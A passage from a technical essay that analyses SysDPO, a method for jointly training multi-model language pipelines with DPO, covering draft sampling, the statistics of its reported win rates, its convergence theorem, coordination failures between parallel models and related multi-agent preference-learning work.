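$$S_\theta(z) = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{k} p_1(y^\alpha \mid x)\, p_2(z \mid x, y^\alpha)$$

4. These sums take the place of the probabilities in the DPO loss, and both models take a training step. The drafter then writes new drafts for the next step, since its most likely drafts may have changed.

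The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,z_w,\,z_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{S_\theta(z_w)}{S_{\text{ref}}(z_w)} - \beta \log \frac{S_\theta(z_l)}{S_{\text{ref}}(z_l)}\right)\right]$$

The same drafts appear in all four sums. With two drafts, each pair requires twelve scoring passes and the time to write the drafts, compared with four scoring passes in ordinary DPO. The developer also cannot compute the reference models' scores in advance, because the drafts keep changing.

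The method does not work for the image pipeline because weighing one caption against another requires the actual probability of each image. An image generator's denoising errors can substitute for a log-ratio, but not for this probability.

Wang and colleagues use diverse beam search to find drafts that are both likely and distinct. Ordinary beam search builds a text token by token and keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts, which often differ by only a word or two. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) divides the partial texts into groups and penalises each group for resembling the earlier ones, for example by using the same token at the same position. The method is identical to ordinary beam search when there is only one group, and it explores the most when each partial text has its own group.

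Wang and colleagues used one group per draft and a penalty of 20. Common implementations subtract this penalty from a token's log-probability if an earlier group has used the token at the same position. A second draft would then repeat the token only if it was nearly 500 million times more likely than the best alternative. Adding a word near the start of a draft can still avoid the penalty, because it shifts everything after it by one position.

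Two examples in the paper show what this does. The first is a question about what a character in *The Hunger Games* cuts from another's arm, but the plot summary supplied with it ends before that scene. Random sampling produced the same wrong answer, "Haymitch Abernathy", twice. Diverse beam search produced a similar wrong answer and the correct one, that the question cannot be answered. In the second example, the task is to write a sentence about a restaurant with prices of £20–25. The second draft from diverse beam search differed from the first, but it gave the prices as £18–22.

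### Which drafts the models learn from

The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its log. Applying this to each product in the sum gives

$$\nabla \log S_\theta(z) = \sum_{\alpha} w_\alpha(z)\, \nabla\big[\log p_1(y^\alpha \mid x) + \log p_2(z \mid x, y^\alpha)\big], \qquad w_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_1(y^\alpha \mid x)\, p_2(z \mid x, y^\alpha)}{S_\theta(z)}$$

The gradient is therefore an average over the drafts, weighted by each draft's share of the sum. In the three-draft example, the shares are 0.08, 0.85 and 0.07. By Bayes' rule, a draft's share is the probability that it led to the answer, if the drafts in the sum were the only possible ones.

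The drafter's log-probability of a draft is the same for both answers, so only the difference in shares affects its training. With $m$ for the margin, the drafter's gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m) \sum_{\alpha} \big[w_\alpha(z_w) - w_\alpha(z_l)\big]\, \nabla \log p_1(y^\alpha \mid x)$$

Training raises a draft's probability if the draft has a larger share of the preferred answer's sum than of the dispreferred answer's. With only one draft, both shares are 1 and the drafter learns nothing, so the method needs at least two drafts.

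Here is an invented example with two drafts:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the draft | −60 | −66 |
| Log-probability of the preferred answer, given the draft | −60 | −62 |
| Total for the preferred answer | −120 | −128 |
| Share of the preferred answer's sum | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Log-probability of the dispreferred answer, given the draft | −70 | −61 |
| Total for the dispreferred answer | −130 | −127 |
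| Share of the dispreferred answer's sum | 0.05 | 0.95 |

For the preferred answer, the totals differ by 8, so draft A counts $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as much as draft B. This is not an extreme case, because a difference of 0.02 per token adds up to 8 when the draft and answer have 400 tokens together.

It does no harm here, because draft B dominates the other sum. The difference in shares is 0.95 for A and −0.95 for B, so the drafter learns to write A rather than B. But if the dispreferred answer had a log-probability of −70 given draft B as well, draft A would dominate both sums, the differences would shrink to about 0.002, and the drafter would learn almost nothing from the pair. The refiner would still learn, but almost entirely from draft A.

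A strong diversity penalty may make this more common. It forces the second draft away from the drafter's most probable wording, which lowers that draft's probability. The second draft then contributes little to either sum, even though it differs from the first.

Wang and colleagues also tried drawing four drafts and keeping the two that made the preferred answer look most and least likely to win according to the refiner. This should increase the difference in shares. The results were similar to those with two drafts from diverse beam search, but training fluctuated slightly more.

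### The effect of the missing drafts

Every product in the full sum is positive, so leaving some out always makes the sum too small. What matters for the loss is how this affects the ratios. Let $c_\theta(z)$ be the fraction of the full sum that the drawn drafts cover under the current models, and $c_{\text{ref}}(z)$ the same fraction under the reference models. Then

$$\log \frac{S_\theta(z)}{S_{\text{ref}}(z)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \log \frac{c_\theta(z)}{c_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

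The last term is the error. It is zero at the start of training, when the current and reference models are identical, and can grow as they diverge. Because the drafts come from the current drafter, they will often account for a larger share of the sum under the current models than under the reference models, which makes the log-ratios too high. The errors for the two answers cancel only if they are equal.

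For example, suppose the drafts cover 40% of the preferred answer's sum under the current models and 10% under the reference models, and 20% and 10% of the dispreferred answer's. The preferred answer's log-ratio is then too high by 1.39 and the dispreferred answer's by 0.69. At a beta of 0.5, the margin is too high by 0.35, so the pair receives less weight than it should. With other percentages, the margin could equally be too low.

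Drawing more drafts should reduce the error, but it is hard to say how quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that some set of $k$ drafts always has an error of at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many drafts. They do not know how close diverse beam search comes to the best set. The theorem also bounds the absolute error in the probabilities, but the loss depends on their logs. For an answer with a probability of $e^{-120}$, even a tiny absolute error can change the log a great deal.

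### The test with two language models

Wang and colleagues used two copies of the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, one as drafter and one as refiner, and trained them without sharing parameters. The preference pairs came from Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, a dataset of instructions with a chosen and a rejected answer. The paper says the dataset has 129,000 instructions, but Argilla, a company that makes tools for such datasets, counts 12,859 pairs in a tutorial, so the paper's figure is probably ten times too high. Training used two drafts per pair and a beta of 0.5, and took about 30 hours on one H200 GPU.

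The researchers set aside 193 instructions for evaluation and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the pipeline's answers with two alternatives. One was the dataset's chosen answer, and the other came from the same pipeline with its models prompted to work together but not trained further. The researchers also trained each model separately with ordinary DPO on the same dataset before connecting them, and ran SysDPO-Sampling with one of the models frozen.

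| Pipeline | Win rate against the chosen answers | Win rate against the untrained pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.8% | – |
| Both models trained separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| SysDPO-Sampling, drafter only | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| SysDPO-Sampling, refiner only | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| SysDPO-Sampling, both models | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Joint training comes first in both columns, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training the pipeline as a whole is better. They point out that this test favoured separate training, since the two models do much the same job and the dataset suits both. A planner and a tool user would each need a separate preference dataset, which may not exist.

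The lead over separate training is small, however, for a test with 193 prompts. In the first column it is 3.2 percentage points, or about six prompts. If each prompt is a simple win or loss, a win rate of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/193}$, which is 2.9 points for the 19.8% and 2.7 points for the 16.6%. If we treat the two as independent samples, their difference has a standard error of 3.9 points.

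That is too pessimistic, because both pipelines answered the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that in such paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Its data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold exactly for win rates. Even with a standard error of 2.8 points, chance could easily produce a gap of 3.2 points.

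The second column gives somewhat stronger evidence, with a gap of 9.1 points, or 1.9 to 2.6 standard errors depending on the calculation. The two columns are not independent confirmation, because both contain ratings of answers to the same prompts. A direct comparison between the jointly and separately trained pipelines would have been more informative.

It is much clearer that SysDPO-Sampling improves on the untrained pipeline. The 66.4% is more than four standard errors above 50%, and training only one model also gives a win rate well above 50%. Wang and colleagues find that the refiner matters more, probably because it writes the final answer and sees both the question and the draft. This is plausible, but training only the refiner beats training only the drafter by just about one standard error in either column. Joint training's lead over training only the refiner is also about one standard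 error or less.

There is also no sign that the two models gain anything extra from learning together. Against the chosen answers, training the drafter alone adds 3.2 points and training the refiner alone adds 5.3, while training both adds 7.0, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. The paper does not compare the pipeline with a single Qwen model trained with DPO, so it is unclear whether having two models helps.

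*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using standard errors of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 15 questions, they can give error bars that have zero width or extend beyond 100%. The warning matters little here because the Wilson interval, a method made for smaller samples, gives a range of about 15% to 26% around the 19.8%, compared with 14% to 25% from the simple formula.

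Errors by the judge are a bigger concern, because more prompts would not remove them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on a language model's raw verdicts produce too many false positives, even when the model agrees well with people. The remedy is to have people judge some of the same answers and correct for the difference between their verdicts and the model's. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as their only judge.

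The choice of training step may have raised the scores too. The win rate against the untrained pipeline peaked at around step 10 when only the drafter was trained, step 40 when only the refiner was, and step 55 when both were, then declined slightly in all three runs. Wang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, which other researchers have found starts sooner in small models. If the reported scores come from these peaks, some of the gains are luck, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

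### Beam search, random sampling and a third model

In a further comparison, Wang and colleagues varied how the drafter chose its drafts during training. The win rates are again against the untrained pipeline:

| Number of drafts | Diverse beam search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| 3 | – | 67.0% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| 5 | – | 66.0% |

They conclude that diverse beam search is consistently better and that two drafts may be enough. But all six figures lie within 2.5 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 3.4. The figure for two drafts from diverse beam search is 68.5% here but 66.4% in the paper's main experiment, which appears to use the same setting. That unexplained gap is larger than the advantage of beam search over random sampling. If the table used 66.4%, random sampling would be ahead at two drafts.

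Random sampling may also have been at a disadvantage. It already produces likely drafts more often, so multiplying each draft by its probability counts that probability twice. The usual correction divides each product by the probability of sampling that draft, but the paper mentions no such step. Even with the correction, the sums would vary from one draw to the next. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), which applies DPO to a language model whose likelihoods also have to be estimated, notes that such randomness adds variance to both the loss and its gradient.

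More drafts did not improve the results, perhaps because two are enough, or perhaps because one draft dominates the sum however many others the drafter adds. The paper does not report each draft's share of the sum, which would distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also tried a pipeline of three models, where two drafters answered the question independently and a third model combined their answers. With the training settings unchanged, the trained pipeline beat its untrained version 58% of the time. If they used the same 193 prompts, the margin of error is about seven points, which gives a range of 51% to 65%. The sum in this pipeline runs over every pair of drafts, so a handful of samples probably covers less of it than with one drafter.

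## Whether separate models can reach the jointly best behaviour

Adding up the log-ratios of several models gives a loss that a program can minimise, but the models may be unable to produce the behaviour that the loss is designed to reach. Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO leads to the right distribution over final outputs, under assumptions that few real pipelines meet. Under more ordinary assumptions, whether the models can reach the joint optimum depends on what each one receives as input. Models in a chain can reach it if each receives the request and the message before it. Models that run in parallel often cannot, and DPO may then leave them far below the best they could do.

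### What the SysDPO theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a property that Wang and colleagues call "beta-perfect alignment". A pipeline has it if, for every input $x$ and any two final outputs,

$$\frac{P(z_1 \succ z_2 \mid x)}{P(z_2 \succ z_1 \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If people prefer one output to another three times out of four, the left side is 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pipeline must produce the preferred output nine times as often as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the property means that $p(z \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$, which is the usual formula for the best policy when the reference model gives every output the same probability.

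The theorem says that SysDPO-Direct, the version for recorded intermediate outputs, produces a beta-perfect pipeline under five premises:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on the final outputs.
2. There are unlimited preference data.
3. The reference model is uniform, so every possible run has the same probability.
4. Every combination of an intermediate and a final output can occur in the data.
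5. The models can reach the lowest possible loss, which means reproducing all the choice probabilities at once.

The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, the probabilities of any two runs must satisfy

$$\frac{p(y_1, z_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2, z_2 \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,z_1) - r(x,z_2))/\beta}$$

The right side does not contain the intermediate outputs. Two runs with the same final output must therefore be equally likely, however much their intermediate outputs differ. If there are $N$ possible intermediate outputs, this gives

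$$p(y, z \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}{\sum_{z'} e^{r(x,z')/\beta}}$$

Adding this up over all intermediate outputs leaves the second factor, which is the beta-perfect distribution.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a final model that has learned to give good outputs whatever intermediate output it receives. The formula implies something stronger, because its first factor is the same for every intermediate output and every request. The ideal first model therefore writes random strings, such as gibberish captions in the pipeline that draws angry cats, and the ideal final model ignores them.

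The image generator in that pipeline receives only a caption, not the user's request. If it ignores the caption, it must draw from the same distribution of images for every request. No choice of parameters can then satisfy the fifth premise, unless people want the same images for every request. The theorem therefore does not cover the paper's own image pipeline. It can cover the drafter and refiner, because the refiner also receives the question, but the refiner would then answer without using the draft.

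The ideal messages are meaningless because the reference model is uniform. An ordinary reference model changes the optimum even with unlimited data, and it is the only part of the objective that favours a sensible caption over a random string when both lead to the same image. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the reference model should not matter when data are unlimited, and that real training needs one because data are scarce.

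### The best models for an ordinary reference

Suppose a planner writes a message $y$ for the request $x$, and a tool user that sees both produces the final output $z$. If we treat the whole run as one output, the best distribution over runs is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. To divide it between the two models, let

$$V(x,y) = \sum_z p_{2,\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$$

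This is the same sum that cancelled between the language model and the image generator in SysDPO-Direct. Multiplying and dividing by it gives

$$p^*(y,z \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{p_{1,\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, V(x,y)}{Z(x)}}_{\text{planner}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\frac{p_{2,\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y)\, e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}{V(x,y)}}_{\text{tool user}}$$

The first factor sums to 1 over all messages, and the second sums to 1 over all final outputs for a given message. Each is therefore a distribution that one model could have, and two models with these distributions together reach the joint optimum exactly.

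The tool user's formula is the same as for a single model. The planner's formula also has this form if we define the soft value of a message as $U(x,y) = \beta \log V(x,y)$. It then multiplies the planner's reference probability for each message by $e^{U/\beta}$, with the soft value in place of a reward.

In an invented example with beta at 1, the reference planner writes plan A or plan B with equal probability. Plan A always leads to an itinerary with a reward of 1. With plan B, the reference tool user produces an itinerary with a reward of 3 half the time and −1 the other half.

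| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with the reference tool user | 1 | 1 |
| Soft value | 1 | 2.33 |
| Best planner's probability | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Best tool user's chance of the itinerary with reward 3 | – | 0.98 |

The two plans have the same average reward, but plan B has a higher soft value because the trained tool user will rarely produce the bad itinerary. If the tool user were frozen, the planner's best policy would depend on the average reward, which gives no reason to prefer B. Some search-tree methods average the results of several continuations, which estimates the average reward, not the soft value. The soft value approaches the average reward when beta is very large, and approaches the highest reward the tool user can obtain when beta is close to 0.

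For a longer chain, the calculation works backwards from the end, computing each message's soft value from the soft values of the messages that could follow it. *From r to Q* derives this for the tokens of a single language model. At the optimum, beta times the log-ratio of a step equals the soft value after the step minus the soft value before it.

In the example, the soft value before the planner writes anything is $\beta \log Z$, or 1.87. Writing plan B raises it to 2.33, so the planner's log-ratio is 0.46. The good itinerary then has a reward of 3, so the tool user's log-ratio is 0.67. The two log-ratios sum to 1.13, the reward minus the starting value. Each model's log-ratio measures how much its own output improved the run's prospects. *From r to Q* suggests applying a form of DPO to systems such as DALL-E 3, where a language model writes the input for an image generator, but its experiments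 use single models.

Because the formulas are separate, the models also need not learn at the same time. The tool user's best response to a plan does not depend on how often the planner writes that plan, and the soft values depend only on the reference tool user and the rewards. In theory, one could train the tool user on the final reward for every plan and train the planner separately on soft values. But this requires estimating the soft values, and a tool user with limited capacity may have to do worse on some plans to do better on others.

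### What the two losses restrain

SysDPO-Direct uses the probability of a whole run, while SysDPO-Sampling approximates that of the final output alone. The chain rule for KL divergence shows what difference this makes. The divergence of a whole run from its reference can be split in the order in which the models work:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y,z)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y,z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y)\big)$$

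All the terms also depend on the request $x$, omitted here for brevity. The first term on the right is the planner's drift, and the second is the tool user's average drift over the planner's messages. The same total can be split in the opposite order:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y,z)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y,z)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid z)\big)$$

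The objective behind the final-output loss contains only the first term on the right, the drift in what the user sees. The objective behind SysDPO-Direct also contains the second term, which measures changes in the messages that lead to a given final output.

If the models can represent the joint optimum, both losses lead to the same distribution of final outputs. The recorded-run loss also determines the mix of messages. At its optimum, the second term is zero, so the runs that end in a given final output contain the same mix of messages as before training. The final-output loss has the same value for every mix of messages that leads to the same distribution of final outputs.

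For example, suppose a drafter answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and a refiner repeats the draft 99% of the time. Now suppose the drafter instead answers "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, and the refiner reverses the draft 99% of the time. The user still sees "yes" 89% of the time, so the divergence between the final outputs is zero. The divergence between the whole runs is 6.3, of which 1.8 comes from the drafter and 4.5 from the refiner. At a beta of 0.5, the penalty on a whole run is about 3.1 points of reward, while the final-output objective has no penalty.

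Training starts from the reference models and moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to produce such a complete reversal. But the final-output loss does not penalise smaller changes of the same sort, such as drafts becoming hard for a person to follow while the refiner can still use them. This matters if the operator reads the drafts to check how the pipeline reached its answer.

### Models that work side by side

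The exact split between planner and tool user relies on the tool user seeing the plan. In Wang and colleagues' three-model pipeline, the two drafters do not see each other's drafts. The best distribution over pairs of drafts is

$$p^*(y_1, y_2 \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{1,\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\; p_{2,\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\; e^{U(x,\,y_1,\,y_2)/\beta}$$

where $U$ is now the soft value of the two drafts together. Independent drafters can produce this distribution only if $U$ is the sum of one number for each draft. That is unlikely if the drafts complement each other, because a second draft is worth less when it repeats the first.

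The image pipeline has a similar problem, because the generator draws each image separately. If the first lake comes out icier than usual, the second should be icier too, but the generator cannot adjust the second image to match the first. More precise captions can reduce the problem by leaving less of each image to random variation.

The simplest example has two models, each of which writes one bit without seeing the other's. The reward is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each reference model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and beta is 0.25.

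A single model that wrote both bits would multiply the probability of 01 and 10 by $e^{1/0.25}$, or about 54.6, relative to 00 and 11. The bits would then differ $54.6/55.6$, or 98.2%, of the time.

Now train two separate models with DPO on unlimited Bradley-Terry choices, with all six pairs of outputs equally common. Let $a$ be the log-odds that the first model writes 1, and $b$ the same for the second model. The margin between 10 and 00 is then $\beta a$, because only the first bit changes, and the margin between 01 and 11 is $-\beta a$. People choose the output with different bits 73% of the time in both cases. One pair pushes $a$ up exactly as hard as the other pushes it down, and the same is true of $b$. Writing $g(u) = -\log \sigma(\beta u) - \log \sigma(-\beta u)$, the total loss over the six pairs is

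$$g(a) + g(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(a-b)$$

The function $g$ is convex, symmetric and smallest at zero, so the only minimum is $a = b = 0$. Both models remain at 50%, and the bits differ half the time. The average loss per pair stays at 0.69, its value before training, whereas a single model writing both bits could reach 0.62.

The theorem's premises about choices, data, reference and coverage all hold here. Only the fifth premise fails, because separate models cannot reach the lowest possible loss. But they can do much better than 50%. One model could nearly always write 1 and the other nearly always 0, and reward maximisation with the same KL penalty finds this solution. Let $m$ be the first model's probability of writing 1 minus its probability of writing 0, and suppose the second model has the opposite value, $-m$. At an optimum,

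$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2\beta}\right)$$

With beta at 0.25, the solution is $m \approx 0.96$. Each model writes its favoured bit about 98% of the time, and the bits differ in about 96% of runs.

| | Bits differ | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One model writing both bits | 98.2% | 0.83 |
| Separate models, reward maximisation | 95.8% | 0.66 |
| Separate models, DPO on equally common pairs | 50.0% | 0.50 |

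Reward maximisation also has a zero gradient when both models are at 50%, but that point is unstable if beta is below 0.5. If the first model happens to write 1 slightly more often, the second gets more reward by writing 0 more often, which in turn increases the first model's reward for writing 1. At a beta of 0.5 or above, the KL penalty outweighs this gain and reward maximisation stays at 50% too, although a single model writing both bits at a beta of 0.5 would make them differ 88% of the time.

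Two earlier results about limited networks apply here, because two models without access to each other's outputs form a limited network. Such models can express only rewards that add a score for the first bit to a score for the second. According to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO finds the closest such reward, which here gives every answer the same score because each value of each bit wins equally often. The advantage that Shi and colleagues prove for RLHF also appears.

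The result depends heavily on the equal mix of pairs. If the dataset never contains 01, DPO can fit the remaining three pairs perfectly. The first model then learns to write 1 and the second to write 0, each 98% of the time, so the bits differ in 96% of runs. Omitting 01 therefore improves the result here, even though the theorem requires every combination to occur.

Real models are rarely so evenly balanced, but a small imbalance does not solve the problem. Suppose the first reference model writes 1 and the second writes 0, each 60% of the time. Before training, the bits differ 52% of the time. DPO on pairs sampled from these models raises this to only 63%, while reward maximisation raises it to 97%.

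Sampling new pairs from the current models throughout training helps more. In the original example, any small lean towards one of the two good outputs then makes that output more common in the data, which strengthens the lean. DPO reaches about 96%, close to reward maximisation. But fresh pairs do not help every limited policy, as Shi and colleagues show.

### Evidence from multi-agent learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents to act together, call the two-bit example the XOR game. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that agents with separate policies can learn to choose different actions through ordinary reward maximisation, but agents sharing one policy cannot. If both write 1 with probability $\alpha$, they differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which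 is at most 50%. A pipeline that runs the same model twice in parallel on the same prompt has this limit whatever the training method. Giving each copy a different role in its prompt would remove the limit.

Many multi-agent methods instead learn a separate value for each agent's actions and combine these values into a value for the whole team. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Coupled Value Factorization* (Wang and Zhan, 2023) states that this requires the agents' individually best actions to form the best joint action. The XOR game violates this condition, because either action can be right for each agent. Fu and colleagues prove that no values satisfying the condition can represent the game's rewards.

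The difficulty becomes worse when agents learn from stored data, as in DPO. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) studies agents that each improve their own action while assuming that the others act as they did in the dataset. In a game where the agents must choose matching actions, they can then miss the optimum even with infinite data if the recorded actions are centred on zero. *CODA* (2026) found that generating extra data with high estimated rewards did not solve such problems, but generating data that followed the current policies reduced them. This agrees with the effect of fresh pairs in the two-bit example, although the methods in both papers learn from rewards instead of preferences.

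Learning a good joint policy first and then splitting it into separate policies does not solve the problem either. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) tested a version of the XOR game with continuous actions, in which the best pairs of actions are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The joint policy learned both pairs. Separate policies trained to imitate it became almost independent and put most of their probability near the centre, away from both pairs.

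O-MAPL is a method for training several agents directly on preferences. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, start with pairs of trajectories, which are records of what all the agents observed and did over time. As in DPO, there is no separate reward model. The method works as follows:

1. Each agent has a network that gives values to its own actions and another that gives values to its own situation. A weighted sum combines them into a team value $Q$ for each joint action and a team value $V$ for each situation.

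2. The reward of a step is written as $Q$ minus the discounted value $V$ of the situation that follows. Training adjusts the networks so that these rewards, added up over each trajectory, explain the observed preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.

3. A further loss keeps $V$ consistent with $Q$, using the same formula that defines the soft value of a message.

4. Each agent learns to imitate its own recorded actions, with a weight of $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$ on each. The agent therefore gives more weight to actions that were part of a good joint action.

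The first step combines the agents' action values in a weighted sum. With fixed weights, this guarantees that every local optimum of the preference loss in those values is also a global optimum. The guarantee is lost if a deeper network combines the values instead.

Bui and colleagues prove "global-local consistency", which means that the agents' separately trained policies also solve the imitation problem for the whole team. The comparison includes only team policies that are products of independent policies, so the proof does not show that independent policies can match the best joint policy. It works because the log of such a product is a sum with one term per agent, and each agent can maximise its own term. Some of the paper's other results also assume that the agents who produced the data acted independently given their own observations.

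The two-bit example shows how much this restriction can matter. Suppose the first three steps work perfectly and $Q$ equals the true reward. In the fourth step, 01 and 10 each receive 54.6 times the weight of 00 or 11. But the first agent writes 0 in one of the good outputs and 1 in the other, so it imitates both equally and its probability of writing 0 stays at 50%. The same happens to the second agent.

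Reward maximisation avoids this because it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the joint optimum. This divergence is large when the agents often produce outputs that are rare under $p^*$, so they settle on one good output. Weighted imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$, which is large when the agents rarely produce an output that is common under $p^*$. They therefore have to cover both good outputs, which independent agents can do only by also producing the bad ones.

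In practice, O-MAPL performed well. Bui and colleagues tested it on 19 combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II, with 2,000 preference pairs for each. No human preference data existed for these tasks. One set of labels marked trajectories from better-trained agents as preferred, and GPT-4o produced the other from summaries of how each battle ended, at a total cost of about $42. Averaged over the 19 scenarios, the win rates were:

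| Method | Labels from data quality | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Preference learning for each agent separately | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward model, then multi-agent reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Joint preference loss with a plain sum of values | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Training each agent separately on the preferences was worse than copying the preferred trajectories. Most of the improvement came from using one preference loss for the whole team, which is also the central idea of SysDPO. O-MAPL's learned weights improved on the plain sum by about three points. Its win rates varied widely within each scenario, but with the first set of labels it had the highest in 16 of the 19 scenarios and tied for the highest in another. It also came first on all three simulated robot tasks, where each agent controls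 part of the robot's body.

These tests provide little evidence about problems like the two-bit example. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that StarCraft II does not have many equally good but incompatible solutions. Agents can do well there if each learns actions that are usually good, so using independent policies hurts performance less.

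Pipelines can address this by letting one model see the other's output, which is often impossible for agents acting at the same moment. In the two-bit example, the first model could write either bit at random and the second could write the opposite 98.2% of the time. This is the joint optimum, and DPO reaches it even when all pairs are equally common. Fu and colleagues used this approach to learn every solution of the XOR game with one policy. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) compared it with an alternative that uses random masks to break the tie between identical agents. Both succeeded every time in the game sizes used for training, and no other method tested did. Two parallel drafters would take longer with this approach, because the second has to wait for the first to finish.

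## Turning one verdict into preference pairs for each model

Suppose a planner outlines an answer and a writer turns the outline into text. In one run, the outline misses an important point, but the writer adds it. In another, the outline is complete, but the writer garbles it. A reader prefers the first text. SysDPO-Direct then makes the incomplete outline more likely and the complete one less likely, because it treats everything in the preferred run as better and gives every component the same weight.

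Over many pairs, such mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose complete outlines lead to a good text 80% of the time and poor outlines 30% of the time. If a pair contains one run of each kind and exactly one good text, the complete outline is in the preferred run 90% of the time. But if the rates are 55% and 45%, this falls to 60%, so two pairs in five train the planner to prefer the poor outline. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes DPO on whole runs as coarse supervision for a model that reasons over several turns.

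A developer can instead give each model its own preference pairs. To compare two outlines, the developer can run the writer several times on each and see which leads to better texts on average. The pair of outlines then trains only the planner, with the ordinary DPO loss.

### Why both candidates need the same context

A model's context is everything it receives as input. Let $c_w$ and $c_l$ be the contexts of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. The reward gap in the derivation of DPO is then

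$$r(c_w,y_w) - r(c_l,y_l) = \beta\big[\rho(c_w,y_w) - \rho(c_l,y_l)\big] + \beta \log \frac{Z(c_w)}{Z(c_l)}$$

The last term vanishes if the contexts are the same. If they differ, leaving it out can train the model to favour the worse output for a context. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference writer produces two equally likely texts from each outline. The texts from outline A have rewards of 3 and 2, and those from outline B have rewards of 1 and 0. A developer marks the text with reward 2 as preferred over the text with reward 1.

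The preferred text is the worse of the two that outline A can lead to, and the rejected text is the better of the two that outline B can lead to. The best writer's log-ratios for these texts are therefore −0.62 and 0.38, a difference of −1. DPO without the last term trains the writer towards a difference of +1. This makes the writer worse with both outlines, because it attributes the outline's quality to the writer.

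*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this error in several methods for models that answer questions about images. Those methods compare outputs across two different images and cancel the two partition functions as if they were equal.

The problem also arises when a method trains on single outputs, since there is no second output to cancel the partition function. According to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), the model has to learn this term explicitly. *Similarity is Not All You Need* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the term out and trains a summariser on one summary at a time, according to whether each summary led to a correct answer. On an easy question, almost any summary leads to a correct answer, so the loss pushes the model to make almost all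 of them more likely than before, which is impossible because their probabilities have to add up to one.

In tasks with many turns, two runs usually pass through different situations, each with its own partition function. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the objective to penalise changes in how often the model reaches each situation and takes each action there, which makes the partition function the same for every situation. It also adjusts for the different lengths of the two runs.

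Using only pairs with the same context is simpler. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that fills in web forms while a checker passes or fails each step. In two attempts at the same task, the agent reached the same page, then set a priority field to "High" in one, as the task required, and to "Low" in the other. Pairing these two actions isolates a single decision, so training does not penalise the rest of the failed attempt. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) likewise turns the outcomes of whole runs into comparisons between branches from the same point.

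Unlike web pages, the text that one language model passes to another seldom repeats exactly. In most pipelines, the developer therefore has to create shared contexts by keeping the earlier outputs fixed and sampling the next model several times.

### Branching at every stage

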